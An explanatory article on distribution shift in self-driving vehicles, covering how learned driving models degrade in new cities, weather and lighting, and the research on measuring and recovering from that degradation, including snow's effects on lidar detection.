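# Distribution shift in self-driving vehicles and why their limits are hard to know in advance

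## What does a self-driving system learn from, and what is distribution shift?

A self-driving system is a set of sensors, computers and software that steers, accelerates and brakes a road vehicle. Engineers used to write most of the software by hand. Developers now train large parts of it, and in some cars nearly all of it, on recordings of driving. An algorithm adjusts the numerical settings of a model until its outputs come close to what the recorded drivers did, or to labels that people attached to the recordings. A model trained this way tends to work well in conditions like the recorded ones, but this does not show how well it will work in other conditions. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in the training data and the conditions in which the model is used. The difference may be small, such as a lorry of an unfamiliar shape, or large, such as January in Finland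 for a system built and tested in California.

On 10 November 2026, Finland's transport agency, Traficom, confirmed that it had recognised a Dutch approval of Tesla's supervised driving system, according to dawn.fi's *Teslan Avustettu ajo sai luvan Suomen teille* (2026). The system, formerly sold as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), is now called Tesla Assisted Driving. Traficom warned that snow, slush or dirt on the cameras can weaken the system or stop it. Tesla's recordings presumably contain some snow, because Canadians already use the system, but the amount and kind of snow matter a good deal.

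### From sensor readings to steering and braking

The older design is a chain of modules, which *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes stage by stage. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) produce raw readings. A localisation module compares these with a stored map to work out where the car is. Perception finds the objects in the scene, such as a cyclist twenty metres ahead, and estimates their positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts where the cyclist will be over the next several seconds. Planning chooses a path and speed that keep the car clear of her, and control turns that plan into a steering angle and brake pressure.

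Developers usually train only some parts of such a chain. Rules for recognising a cyclist in an image are very hard to write, so perception was an early candidate for learning. Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, once used separate models to detect pedestrians and to detect when a light turned green. Planning stayed closer to ordinary programming for longer. Before 2024, Tesla's system contained thousands of lines of hand-written driving rules.

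The chain is easy to debug because an engineer can inspect what passes from one module to the next, but these interfaces are also its weakness. In their survey of the field, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that a perception module may score well on detection measures that have little to do with planning, and that the planner works from a summary that omits some of the original sensor data.

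End-to-end training addresses this. The training algorithm measures the error in the final output, such as the planned path, and works backwards through the network to find how each internal setting contributed to it. In a modular chain this process stops at the edge of each module, but in an end-to-end system it continues back to the layers that process the camera image. Guan and colleagues define a system as end-to-end when its developer optimises the whole mapping from inputs to outputs for the driving action or plan. Such a system may still have internal structure. The related work in *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) includes networks that go straight from an image and a route command to an action, and others that also learn object detection or depth estimation as side tasks.

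According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla's version 12, released in 2024, replaced the whole stack from camera input to vehicle controls with a single network. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a different design, with three large learned components. The first fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects and quick estimates. The second, a vision-language model (trained on images and text together), interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle by the road. The third, a decoder, then predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's own path. Waymo trains these components end to end, but the system still produces explicit objects and a road layout, and a separate validation layer checks each proposed path before the car follows it.

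People disagree about how much the difference matters. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Axios also noted that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt would favor Waymo, which has a head start. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that both sides exaggerate the contrast, and quotes Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov as saying, "You can still have modules and train things end-to-end." For distribution shift, what the systems share matters more than how they differ. Once planning is learned as well as perception, when the car brakes also depends on what the recordings contained. A hand-written rule about following distance does not change with the training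 data, but it is of little use if perception has missed the car in front.

### What goes into the training data

Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a common two-phase training method. In the first phase, imitation learning, a fleet records human driving and the model learns to predict the human's steering and acceleration. Tesla similarly describes its network as learning patterns that imitate high-quality human driving. A model trained this way handles common situations well and rare ones badly, because the data hold few examples of rare situations and people react to them inconsistently. In the second phase, reinforcement learning, the model acts, often in simulation, and receives rewards for safe, smooth outcomes and penalties for bad ones. Developers focus this phase on difficult cases from the fleet and on synthetic ones.

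The training distribution, meaning the range and relative frequency of situations in the data, depends partly on where the fleet happened to drive and partly on the choices of developers, who can give rare situations extra weight. Waymo (2026) describes a simulator that generates events "almost impossible to capture at scale in reality", such as meeting a tornado or an elephant. The company also trains on data from its own driverless trips, which now cover far more miles than its human-driven ones. This gradually shifts the training data towards the roads Waymo serves, but not towards those of cities where its fleet has never driven.

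### The assumption behind a test score

Developers test a model on recordings they held back from training. If they split the recordings at random, the test cases come from the same distribution as the training cases, so the score is a fair estimate of how well the model will do on new cases from that distribution.

The point is easier to see in symbols. Let x be what the sensors deliver, y the correct answer and f the model. The loss L(f(x), y) is 0 if the model is right and 1 if it is wrong. Let P be the training distribution and Q the operating distribution, that is, the range and relative frequency of situations the vehicle actually meets. Then:

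err(P) = the average of L(f(x), y) over cases drawn from P

err(Q) = the average of L(f(x), y) over cases drawn from Q

The average loss on a test set drawn independently from P approaches err(P) as the set grows. But passengers and pedestrians are exposed to err(Q), and a larger test set from P brings the estimate no closer to it. Treating the two errors as equal requires P and Q to be the same, which is part of the assumption that data are "independent and identically distributed". Without that assumption, good performance on training data does not guarantee good performance on the test distribution, as the background section of *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) explains. In his lecture slides *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, Czarnecki says that true accuracy is unknowable, and that the accuracy of a learned component is accuracy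 on its test set. His examples of a gap between development and operation are everyday ones, such as a camera that has slipped out of calibration, flies splattered on a lidar, a new car shape and a pedestrian in a new pose.

A car's own driving can also produce the gap. Suppose a competent human keeps the car close to the middle of the lane in nearly all the recordings. The trained model steers slightly wrong and drifts half a metre. The camera now has a view that few recordings contain, so the next steering output is a little worse and the drift grows. Guan and colleagues describe how such errors compound until the car leaves its route or collides, even if the weather and city stay the same. One remedy was to add artificial disturbances to the training data so that the model also learned from examples of recovery.

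An open-loop test, which checks the model's outputs against a recording of a human driving, can miss this kind of failure because the outputs don't change what happens next in the recording. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares open-loop testing to stepping into a video replay. In a closed-loop test, the model's actions affect what happens next, so the drift can appear.

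### Three ways for the distribution to change

P assigns a probability p(x, y) to each combination of sensor reading x and correct answer y. This probability equals both p(x) p(y | x) and p(y) p(x | y), where the bar means "given". The usual kinds of shift differ in which of these factors changes.

**Covariate shift** is a change in p(x), the inputs, while p(y | x) stays the same. Snow on familiar roads is the standard driving example. The camera images look different, but a pedestrian in a snowy image is still a pedestrian. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a model that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do it in cartoons. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) treats covariate shift as a lack of data points, which further training data can fix "when possible". It may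 not be possible when the missing conditions are rare or dangerous to record.

**Label shift** is a change in p(y), how common each answer is, while p(x | y), the appearance of each kind of thing, stays the same. For example, a system might move to a city with far more cyclists, who look just like those in its training data. Its detector can still make mistakes because it has also learned how often cyclists occur. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a certain blurred shape at dusk is five times as likely to appear when the object is a cyclist as when it is anything else. If cyclists make up 1% of objects, Bayes' rule gives a probability of about 5% that the shape is a cyclist. If they make up 10%, the probability is about 36%. A detector tuned to the first city will be far too likely to dismiss the shape in the second. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives a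 medical example of the same problem, in which the prevalence of a disease changes.

**Concept shift** is a change in p(y | x), meaning that the same input now calls for a different answer. A driver may generally turn right at a red light after stopping in California but not in most of Europe, so the correct action for the same image of a junction depends on the place. Likewise, a flash of the headlights may mean "after you" in one place and "keep out of my way" in another. No number of extra recordings from the old place fixes this. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks concept shift as the hardest kind for any learned model, because the change happens outside the learning procedure and no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and answers.

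In practice, the categories can overlap. Snow is covariate shift for spotting pedestrians, but for braking it may also be concept shift, because ice can look like a wet road to a camera, and the same image then corresponds to a much longer stopping distance.

### An unchanged model with 28 times the errors

Distribution shift can occur even when the model has seen every kind of data before, if the proportions change. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists this as sub-population shift, where the data are a mixture of groups and only each group's share changes.

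Take a model that misreads the scene in 0.1% of cases on clear roads and in 10% of cases on snow. These figures are invented, and an error here is a misreading, not a crash. If s is the share of driving that takes place on snow, then

overall error = (1 − s) × 0.1% + s × 10%

If snow makes up 0.1% of driving, the overall error rate is 0.0999% + 0.01%, or about 0.11%. If snow makes up 30%, the rate is 0.07% + 3%, or 3.07%. The second rate is about 28 times the first, even though the model is the same.

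| | Snow in 0.1% of driving | Snow in 30% of driving |
|---|---|---|
| Overall error | 0.110% | 3.070% |
| Share of errors that occur on snow | 9% | 98% |
| Overall error if clear-road error halves | 0.060% | 3.035% |
| Overall error if snow error halves | 0.105% | 1.570% |

The lower rows help explain how such a weakness survives development. A team trying to raise its overall score in the mild climate gains a lot by improving driving on clear roads and almost nothing by improving driving on snow. The team may not even know that its model drives poorly on snow, because ten thousand random test cases from the mild climate include only about ten with snow. A model that fails on a tenth of snowy cases has roughly a one-in-three chance of getting all ten right.

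The calculation is also optimistic because it treats the 10% error rate on snow as known and fixed. The rate may be different if the snow in the test set was fresh powder on a sunny mountain road and the snow in the new place is grey slush at night.

Published safety figures raise the same difficulty. Tesla's *Article 39*, the evidence page for its European application, reports 40 to 69% fewer major collisions per mile, depending on the type of road, with the system active than in Teslas driven manually with active safety features. Tesla acknowledges that these fleet comparisons do not control for weather or road surface, so the figures are averages over whatever conditions North American owners chose to use the system in. They do not include the separate rate for winter roads that someone would need to estimate the figure for Finland. Tesla also reports tests on fixed routes in six European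 cities, with results split by weather, which partly fills this gap.

### The declared domain, and who covers the rest

Developers declare the roads, weather, speeds and times of day for which they designed a system, which together are called its operational design domain (ODD). A robotaxi's ODD might be one city, day and night, in anything up to moderate rain. The United Nations vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft rules required manufacturers to describe the ODD's geographic limits, road types and conditions, weather, lighting and traffic, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

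An ODD lists the conditions in which a system is permitted to drive. It doesn't specify how often each condition occurs in the training distribution, or show that the system has performed well in all of them. Both columns of the table above fit inside an ODD that reads "public roads, including snow", so a developer can stay within the ODD and still see the error rate rise many times over.

What happens when the system fails or the car leaves its ODD depends on the level of automation. SAE International, an engineers' association, defines the levels in its standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At Level 2, the system steers and brakes while a human watches the road and must be ready to step in at any moment, with or without a warning. At Level 4, the system does all the driving within its ODD, and no human has to be ready to take over. If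 it cannot continue, it must bring the car to a safe stop by itself, which requires it to detect the problem.

The level indicates who is responsible, but little about how capable the software is. Tesla's system drives on both city streets and motorways, but it is Level 2 because of what Tesla calls design intent. In June, while still assessing the system, Traficom (2026) described the driver's monitoring and intervention as the main way of managing risk. It also said that a deep-learning system may struggle with situations it has not been trained for.

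At Level 2, a human driver corrects some of the errors that distribution shift causes. This improves safety as long as the driver is paying attention, but it makes the software's own performance harder to judge. A supervised system's collision rate reflects the driver and the software together, and it leaves out errors the driver caught in time. Waymo, which has a commercial interest in the point, argues that supervised miles are no substitute for driverless ones because a human in the car may compensate for novel situations without noticing. Supervised driving can still supply the missing evidence if the developer records each intervention along with the weather and road conditions.

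## How far does performance fall in a new place or new weather, and how much can be recovered?

Researchers measure the effect of a distribution shift by training a model in one set of conditions and testing it in another. They compare the result with the model's score in familiar conditions, or with the score of a model trained on data from the new place. Performance often falls sharply, but the size of the drop depends on what changed, which model the researchers tested and how they scored it.

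### German-trained detectors and American cars

In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained lidar-based car detectors on each of five public driving datasets and tested every detector on all five. One dataset, KITTI, was recorded in and around Karlsruhe, Germany, in clear weather and daylight. The other four came from American cities, though one, nuScenes, also included Singapore.

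The detectors had to draw a three-dimensional box around each car. A box counted as correct only if the volume it shared with the true box, divided by the total volume the two boxes covered together, exceeded 0.7. The score was average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more of the cars and draws fewer wrong boxes. On Waymo's dataset, a detector trained on that dataset scored 85.3% for cars in full view within 30 metres, while one trained on KITTI scored 11.9%. The loss was almost as large on KITTI, where the detector trained on KITTI scored 82.5% and the one trained on Waymo's dataset scored 13.1%.

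Much of the drop in performance occurred because American cars are bigger than German ones. The best-selling vehicle in the United States was a Ford pick-up about five metres long, while in Germany it was the Volkswagen Golf, at about four metres. The German-trained detector had learned the usual size of cars in Germany and drew its boxes to match.

A hypothetical example shows how much an error in size can lower the score. Suppose the detector draws a box 4 m long, 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high inside a vehicle that measures 5 m by 2 m by 1.9 m. Seen from above, the overlap is 7.2/10, or 0.72, which just passes. In three dimensions it is 10.8/19, or 0.57, which fails. The real results had the same pattern, with the KITTI detector scoring higher on Waymo's data, at 45.2%, when only the view from above counted. Much of the gap disappeared under a looser overlap rule, which suggests that the detector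 usually found the car but misjudged its size. That is a less serious failure than missing the car, but planning software still needs an accurate position for the rear bumper.

The correction needed only the average size of cars in the new country, which sales figures or a vehicle registry can supply. In one version, Wang and colleagues stretched the lidar points belonging to each car in the training data by the average difference in size, put them back in the scene and trained the detector further. They report a gain of 41.4 percentage points in three-dimensional precision for the easiest cars. Further training on 20 labelled scenes from the new place did nearly as well as training from scratch on 500.

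The detector must predict car size, so this is closest to label shift. It was easy to correct because somebody had identified the difference and the number needed to correct it was public. Other differences between the datasets could not be corrected this way. The single lidar in nuScenes put an average of 86 points on each car, against 1,356 in Waymo's data. The nuScenes-trained detector scored better on recordings from Palo Alto than on its own dataset (89.0% against 73.4%, seen from above), presumably because the Palo Alto car had better sensors. Moving from one dataset to another therefore changes the country, the hardware and often the weather at once.

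### Changing one condition at a time

To separate these effects, Mallak and Maalouf (*Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, 2026) described each driving scene by five factors: rural or urban setting, season, weather, day or night, and whether the other things on the road were cars or animals. They trained networks to drive from camera images under one combination of factors, such as a dry rural road on a summer day with cars, then tested the networks in scenes that differed in one, two or three factors.

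The closed-loop tests ran in VISTA, a simulator that uses recordings of real drives to redraw the camera's view as the simulated car moves away from the recorded path. For each condition, a network drove 100 episodes of 200 steps at 30 steps per second, or just under seven seconds each. An episode counted as a success if no event stopped the run before the end.

The table lists a selection of the drops, averaged over networks and measured against each network's score in its training conditions.

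| What changed | Average drop |
|---|---|
| Dry to rain | 6.9% |
| Summer to autumn | 9.6% |
| Cars to animals | 10.3% |
| Summer to spring | 15.2% |
| Rural to urban, and day to night | 28.6% |
| Day to night | 31.0% |
| Rural to urban | 31.2% |
| Night to day | 67.4% |
| Spring to summer, and day to night | 81.0% |
| Autumn to spring | 84.6% |

The drops do not add up in any simple way. Switching from countryside to city and from day to night together reduced performance slightly less than either change alone, perhaps because street lamps restore some of the edges that darkness hides. A change of season combined with nightfall could ruin performance. Knowing the drop for each factor separately is therefore not enough to work out the drop for an untested combination.

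Some of the extreme values are suspect. The paper describes the training data for only one autumn-trained network, which learned from a single recorded drive, so the 84.6% may reflect that drive more than autumn conditions.

The choice of network made a large difference. A convolutional network, the older standard design for images, succeeded in 40.4% of unfamiliar episodes on average. A vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a set of patches, succeeded in 57.2%. The best results came from feeding images through a foundation model, a large model already trained on huge collections of general images. Mallak and Maalouf left that model unchanged and trained only a small driving network on its output. This approach succeeded in 84.0% of episodes when the foundation model was DINO, 86.4% with CLIP and 88.5% with BLIP-2.

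However, BLIP-2 took about 2.4 seconds to process each image, and a car at 100 km/h covers 65 metres in that time. DINO needed about 40 milliseconds, which is much closer to usable. Giving the plain transformer 16 consecutive images instead of one lowered its success rate to 49.2%, so a longer view of the scene did not help by itself.

### Snow in the simulator

For the BLIP-2 network trained on rural summer days, city streets were much harder than snow on rural roads. It succeeded in 99.1% of episodes on rural roads in winter snow, but in 60.6% on city streets in dry summer daylight.

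This result is weak evidence that snow is easy, because the task was mostly to stay on the road for seven seconds, and a country road keeps its shape in winter. The score didn't measure stopping distance on ice or the ability to spot a pedestrian through spray. The other networks also did less well. Across all the networks, changing from summer to snowy winter, with animals in place of cars, lowered the score by about 24.5%.

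The paper also recommends training on snow. A transformer trained on five recordings of winter driving succeeded in 98.0% of episodes when one factor changed, compared with 65.5% for one trained on five summer recordings. But the winter network's test may have been much easier. If it was tested on the paper's main list of scenes, the only single change it faced was animals on the same snowy road, while the summer network's single changes included night and the city. When two factors changed, the networks were almost level (49.1% for winter, 50.0% for summer), and over all unfamiliar scenes the summer network did slightly better, at 52.4% against 50.9%.

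### A planner from Boston in Singapore

In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested how a new city affects planning. They trained an end-to-end model called SparseDrive on the Boston recordings in nuScenes and tested it on unaltered images from three districts of Singapore. They then repeated the test while their software adjusted the model during the drive.

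The first measure is the average distance between the model's planned path and the human driver's actual path over the next three seconds. The second is the share of planned paths that would have hit something in the recording.

| District | Distance error, before → after adaptation | Collision rate, before → after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Boston (training city) | 0.61 m | 0.01% |
| Holland Village | 1.32 → 1.25 m | 0.51% → 0.47% |
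| One-North | 1.06 → 0.90 m | 0.45% → 0.25% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 → 0.98 m | 0.10% → 0.06% |

The distance error roughly doubled from Boston to Singapore. Adaptation recovered between 10% and 36% of the lost accuracy, which left the error at one and a half to two times the Boston figure. The collision rate rose by a factor of 10 to 51, but one or two more collisions in Boston would change these ratios greatly. The whole nuScenes validation set has about 6,000 images, so if the test used that set, a rate of 0.01% amounts to less than one image.

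Singapore also drives on the left, so some of what the planner had learned in Boston about road position was wrong there. The planner therefore faced concept shift as well as unfamiliar buildings. The result may overstate the difficulty of moving between two cities that drive on the same side.

*RoCA* (2025) reports an error of 0.544 m for SparseDrive in Singapore before any adaptation, about half the figures above for the same model and pair of cities. *RoCA* adds a module that represents driving situations statistically and estimates how uncertain the planner should be. With this module, trained only on Boston data, the error fell to 0.492 m and the collision rate fell from 0.114% to 0.096%.

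Part of the disagreement may come from scoring. Fang and colleagues report an error of 1.13 m for SparseDrive on ordinary nuScenes images when they score only the end points of each plan, and about 0.6 m in a table that uses a different convention. Both studies found that some of the loss in a new city is recoverable, but their absolute errors can't be compared.

### Adapting the model while it drives

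Test-time adaptation means changing a model's settings during use, without labels and without going back to the training data. Fang and colleagues repeat the following steps as new images arrive:

1. The model assigns a probability q to each possible object in the scene. The software computes the entropy of each probability, H(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q), which is high when the model is unsure. With natural logarithms it is 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.20 at q = 0.95.
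2. The software feeds the previous moment's input through the model again and reads off where the model expected the car to be now. It squares the distance between that position and the car's actual position.
3. It adds the average entropy to the squared distance. This sum is the loss, and a lower loss means that the model is more confident about the scene and better at predicting the car's movement.
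4. An optimiser changes a few of the model's settings slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. These settings rescale signals inside the network. In SparseDrive there are 7,680 of them, out of 86 million.
5. The software limits each changed setting to within 0.005 of a running average of its recent values, so that small mistakes do not build up into a large drift.
6. It runs the previous moment's input once more. If the new settings predict the car's position better, they stay. Otherwise the software restores the old ones.
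7. The model makes its next plan with whichever settings survived, and the running average moves towards them.

Across six models, this took about 20 milliseconds per image on average. The separate parts seem to matter. Fang and colleagues tested them on the UniAD model with heavy artificial noise in the camera images. With the safeguards in place, the position term alone improved the planned path but slightly raised the collision rate. The entropy term alone reduced collisions but barely improved the path. Together they recovered 30% of the lost path accuracy and 35% of the rise in collisions. Without step 6, the collision rate was marginally higher than with no adaptation.

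Both signals have a weakness. Lower entropy means more confidence, and a model can become confident that a snowbank is open road. The position term is meant to guard against this, but in the Singapore test a human was driving the recorded car, so every new position showed what a competent local driver had just done. When the model is driving, the car's position depends on the model's own plan. If the car accurately follows a bad plan, the predicted and actual positions will agree, and the loss will not reflect the mistake. A driver-assistance system could use the position signal while its owner drives by hand, but a driverless system would need another source of correction.

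The position signal also depends on knowing where the car is. When the test combined simulated GPS errors of about 2 m with heading errors and blurred images, the method recovered only 4% of the path accuracy UniAD had lost.

In a closed-loop test, five other models did the driving themselves, which partly addresses the concern about who is driving. The test covered ten simulated routes and used image noise rather than a new city. Adaptation raised the overall driving score for all five models, but the detailed results were mixed. TransFuser++ collided on four routes instead of seven. SparseDriveV2 successfully completed six routes with clean images but only one with noise, both before and after adaptation. For models with several possible configurations, the paper reports the one that scored highest after adaptation, which makes the gains look somewhat better than a developer should expect.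 The results don't show how much of the loss in Singapore the method would recover if the model were driving there.

### Night images, real and synthetic

A more direct remedy is to train on the missing conditions. In *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Xu (2025) measured how much this helps at night. Xu trained the same object detector on five sets of 40,000 images, each containing between zero and 20,000 night images, and tested each version only on night images. Xu then repeated the experiment with synthetic night images added to the training data.

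| Real night images out of 40,000 | Precision at night | With synthetic night images added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.8% | 37.9% |
| 5,000 | 41.9% | 44.3% |
| 10,000 | 43.4% | 45.5% |
| 15,000 | 44.1% | 45.4% |
| 20,000 | 45.5% | 45.7% |

The first 5,000 real night images closed about three quarters of the gap between the all-daytime set and the evenly mixed one, and the next 15,000 closed the rest. Synthetic images alone closed a little under half of the gap, and they added almost nothing once half the real images were taken at night. Each result comes from a single random seed, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

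The synthetic images came from CycleGAN, which uses one network to turn day into night and another to turn night into day. Two further networks are trained to distinguish the generated images from real ones, which pushes the first two towards realistic results. The system also learns to recover the original picture after translating it to the other style and back, which discourages it from moving or deleting the cars. A labelled daytime image can then be turned into a night-time image with the same labels.

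Xu needed 4,386 real night images to train the translator, so the method still required collecting night images, though not labelling them. The translator also produced errors, such as patches of green noise in the sky.

*CityGen* (2026) generates training images in the visual style of a new city, using the city's detailed road map and no labels from there. The paper reports consistent improvements in both perception and planning. These images can show a city's appearance and road layout, but information about how local drivers behave, for example at an unmarked junction, has to come from another source.

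### Learning from unlabelled images, or from a prompt

Domain adaptation usually also uses unlabelled images from the new conditions, but it changes the model rather than the images. Maghsoumi, Atia and Fallah (2026) used it in *Weather-Aware Domain Adaptation for Street-View Weather Recognition* to recognise clear weather, rain, snow, fog and sand in street scenes. Most labelled weather photographs do not show the view from a road, so a model trained on them does badly on images from a car's camera.

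They first trained a network on about 9,100 labelled photographs. One part, the encoder, turned each image into a list of numbers, and a classifier turned those numbers into a weather label. They then copied the encoder and trained another network, the discriminator, to tell from the numbers alone whether an image came from the labelled collection or from the street. They adjusted the copied encoder until the discriminator could no longer reliably tell the two apart. Street images then produced similar numbers to the labelled ones, so the original classifier could label them.

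If the two collections contain different mixtures of weather, forcing them to look alike overall may give foggy streets in one collection numbers similar to those for rainy streets in the other. Maghsoumi and colleagues therefore also gave the discriminator the predicted weather, so that it compared fog with fog. Adaptation improved results with all four types of network they tried. The plain version sometimes did very well on one kind of weather but worse on others, while the weather-aware version performed more evenly across them.

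However, the test was a little easier than real use, because the researchers decided when to stop training by checking accuracy on the street images, which requires labels. A developer with only unlabelled images from a new place would have to guess when to stop.

One way to adapt a driving system without changing its parameters is to prompt a language model. In *Prompt-Driven Domain Adaptation for End-to-End Autonomous Driving via In-Context RL*, Khurram, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave a simulated car's driving agent a text description of the road and a record of its earlier actions and their scores. The agent then chose to accelerate, slow down, hold its speed or change lanes. They report safer, smoother and more efficient driving in bad weather than with other prompting methods.

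The prompt stated the weather, though, so the agent did not have to infer it from a degraded image. The agent also scored itself. In the paper's example, it chose to accelerate on a wet road in slight fog and gave itself 0.76 out of 1. That was perhaps reasonable, since the car was moving very slowly and no other vehicle was near, but an agent that misjudges grip will make the same error when it scores itself.

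### Do larger models and more varied data close the gap?

There is a good case that training on many places closes much of the performance gap. If a model has been trained on enough places, a new city may be a new mixture of things it has already seen. The training distribution, P, then becomes broad enough to cover most of the new city's distribution, Q.

The foundation-model results support this most strongly. With BLIP-2, the success rate stayed between 87% and 90% whether one, two or three factors changed, while the plain transformer's fell from 63% to 49%. More varied training data also helped when the added data had no obvious link to the new condition. When Mallak and Maalouf added rural nights to the BLIP-2 network's training, its success rate in the city by day rose from 60.6% to 70.1%, while its success rate on the original summer road fell by less than two points. Wang and colleagues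 similarly found that KITTI, which was recorded on clear days in Germany, was generally the worst dataset to transfer from.

More data alone helped less. In their abstract, Mallak and Maalouf attribute a rise of 11.8 points to an increase from 5 recordings to 14, but the smaller set came from spring and the larger from summer. With the season held fixed, the rise was 4.8 points, from 52.4% to 57.2%. A single autumn recording gave better results than five from spring. More variety sometimes lowered performance. When the BLIP-2 network's training also included city streets, its success on snowy rural roads fell from 99.4% to 94.1%.

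These numbers do not prove that size solves the problem. The driving network had not been trained on snow, darkness or city streets, but the foundation model supplying its input probably had, because such models learn from enormous collections of photographs. The experiments are therefore good evidence that broad coverage helps, but much weaker evidence about conditions that are rarely photographed. Xu's figures suggest that the first few thousand examples matter most. Any fleet can collect thousands of night images in a week, but it would be much harder to collect that many of a road surface that appears on three mornings a year.

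### Company claims about new cities

Companies own the largest models and datasets, and their evidence is harder to assess. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) credits Wayve, a British developer, with showing that large models can drive in new cities without local training data if those cities are close enough to the training distribution. The paper says developers still have to collect local demonstrations where traffic patterns are distinctly different. Stressing this limit helps the paper's case for its own method, which needs no such demonstrations, but the earlier work it cites is consistent with the limit. That work found that driving behaviour differed significantly between cities, and that distance error and collision rate both rose substantially when planners were used in a new city without adaptation.

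It is hard to know in advance whether a new city is close enough to a familiar one for the model to drive well there. A developer who can't measure how much the two cities differ has to find out by driving in the new one. A video of a car handling an unfamiliar city shows that the model can succeed there, but not how often it fails.

To turn such a claim into a measurement, a company would have to publish its failure rates in the new city and at home, counted under the same rules, along with the miles driven, the weather, and how much local mapping and tuning came first. Tesla's European route tests partly do this, although a human supervised the system. Waymo's total of more than 200 million driverless miles comes from cities where the company already operates, so it provides little evidence about the first week in a new one.

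### What recordings and simulated weather leave out

The Boston and Singapore figures come from open-loop tests. These tests take few resources to run, give every model exactly the same input, and show when a change in the image disturbs the plan. But they score each plan only against the path the human drove, although there are often several good paths.

One of the two standard measures can also worsen sharply while the other barely changes. Fang and colleagues added artificial snow to nuScenes images and tested a planner called CoIRL-AD. Its distance error barely changed, from 0.63 to 0.64 m, but its collision rate nearly tripled, from 0.18% to 0.53%. This is possibly because a planner can stay close to the human's path for three seconds by roughly continuing as before, but doing so can cause a collision when something is in the way.

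In a selection of busy Singapore scenes, the Boston-trained planner's collision rate fell from 1.15% to 0.51% when artificial fog was added, and to 0.19% when the brightness was changed. These drops don't show that fog makes junctions safer. The selection covered less than 5% of the Singapore test data, so a few plans could account for them.

The software in these experiments changed only the camera images. This can show which visual disturbances worsen a particular model's performance. For UniAD, artificial snow raised the collision rate from 0.29% to 0.97%, while fog raised it only to 0.32%. But the artificial snow does not bury lane markings or narrow the road with ploughed banks, and tyre grip and other drivers' behaviour stay as they were in the original recording. Planners are also still scored against the human driver's original path and speed, so one that sensibly slows down for the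 snow gets a worse distance score than one that ignores it.

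## What does a Finnish winter change for a system developed in California?

In a Finnish winter, snowflakes reflect laser pulses, slush covers lenses, ploughed snow narrows the road, and a car on ice can need seven times its usual distance to stop. More winter recordings would help with some of these problems, but others require different sensors or a lower speed, however much data the developer has.

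No public study has measured how a production system's performance changes when the same system is moved from California to Finland. The evidence comes from winter recordings made in Canada and Michigan, small trials in Finland, the physics of sensors and tyres, and company and regulator reports on particular systems.

### Snowflakes in the lidar data

A lidar measures distance by timing a pulse of light, which takes about 0.4 microseconds to reach a car 60 m away and return. If a snowflake 5 m away reflects part of the pulse, the lidar records a point in mid-air, and less light reaches the car behind it. Heavy snowfall can therefore add points where there is no obstacle and remove points from real objects.

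Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, measured how much this matters for detecting cars. They used lidar scans from Michigan's Upper Peninsula, with about 30,000 labelled cars, and from the Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions dataset (CADC), recorded around Waterloo, Ontario. To estimate the amount of falling snow, they searched each scan for points with few close neighbours, and then for points that reflected little light. By this count, snowflakes made up 9.0% of the points in the average Michigan scan and 28.3% in the snowiest. In CADC the figures were 6.7% and 21.4%.

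They then ran five car detectors on the Michigan scans. Average precision rose with snowfall for every detector, even though all five had been trained only on KITTI, the clear-weather German dataset.

The snowflakes did make detection worse, since average precision improved by 6.72% when Yang and Bos deleted them from the Michigan scans. But average precision still rose with snowfall after the deletion, so something else about the snowier scans was making cars easier to find. The cars in those scans returned more lidar points, and the number of points on a car was a far better predictor of whether a detector would find it than the amount of snow in the air.

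Snow on the cars probably explains the extra points. Car paint acts partly like a mirror, so when a pulse strikes it at a shallow angle, much of the light bounces away from the sensor. Snow scatters light in all directions, so more of it comes back. A layer of snow also makes the car bigger. Yang and Bos report that they found both effects in a separate study of clean and snow-covered vehicles.

This surprising result doesn't mean that snow makes driving easier, because the study compares heavy snow with light snow, not with a clear day in the same place. It also covers only cars, and a pedestrian has much less surface for snow to settle on. Thick snow presumably collects mostly on parked cars, so the finding may not apply to a car approaching at 80 km/h. Yang and Bos cite earlier work in which vehicle detection fell by up to 50% in heavy snow, but that work pooled recordings from different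 lidars, so the hardware may have caused some of the drop.

Removing the snowflakes from CADC's scans made almost no difference, which Yang and Bos attribute to the smaller number of snow points. Another possible reason is that they had trained these detectors further on half of CADC, because its lidar has 32 beams and KITTI's has 64. These detectors had therefore learned from cars on wintry Canadian streets, unlike the detectors in the Michigan test.

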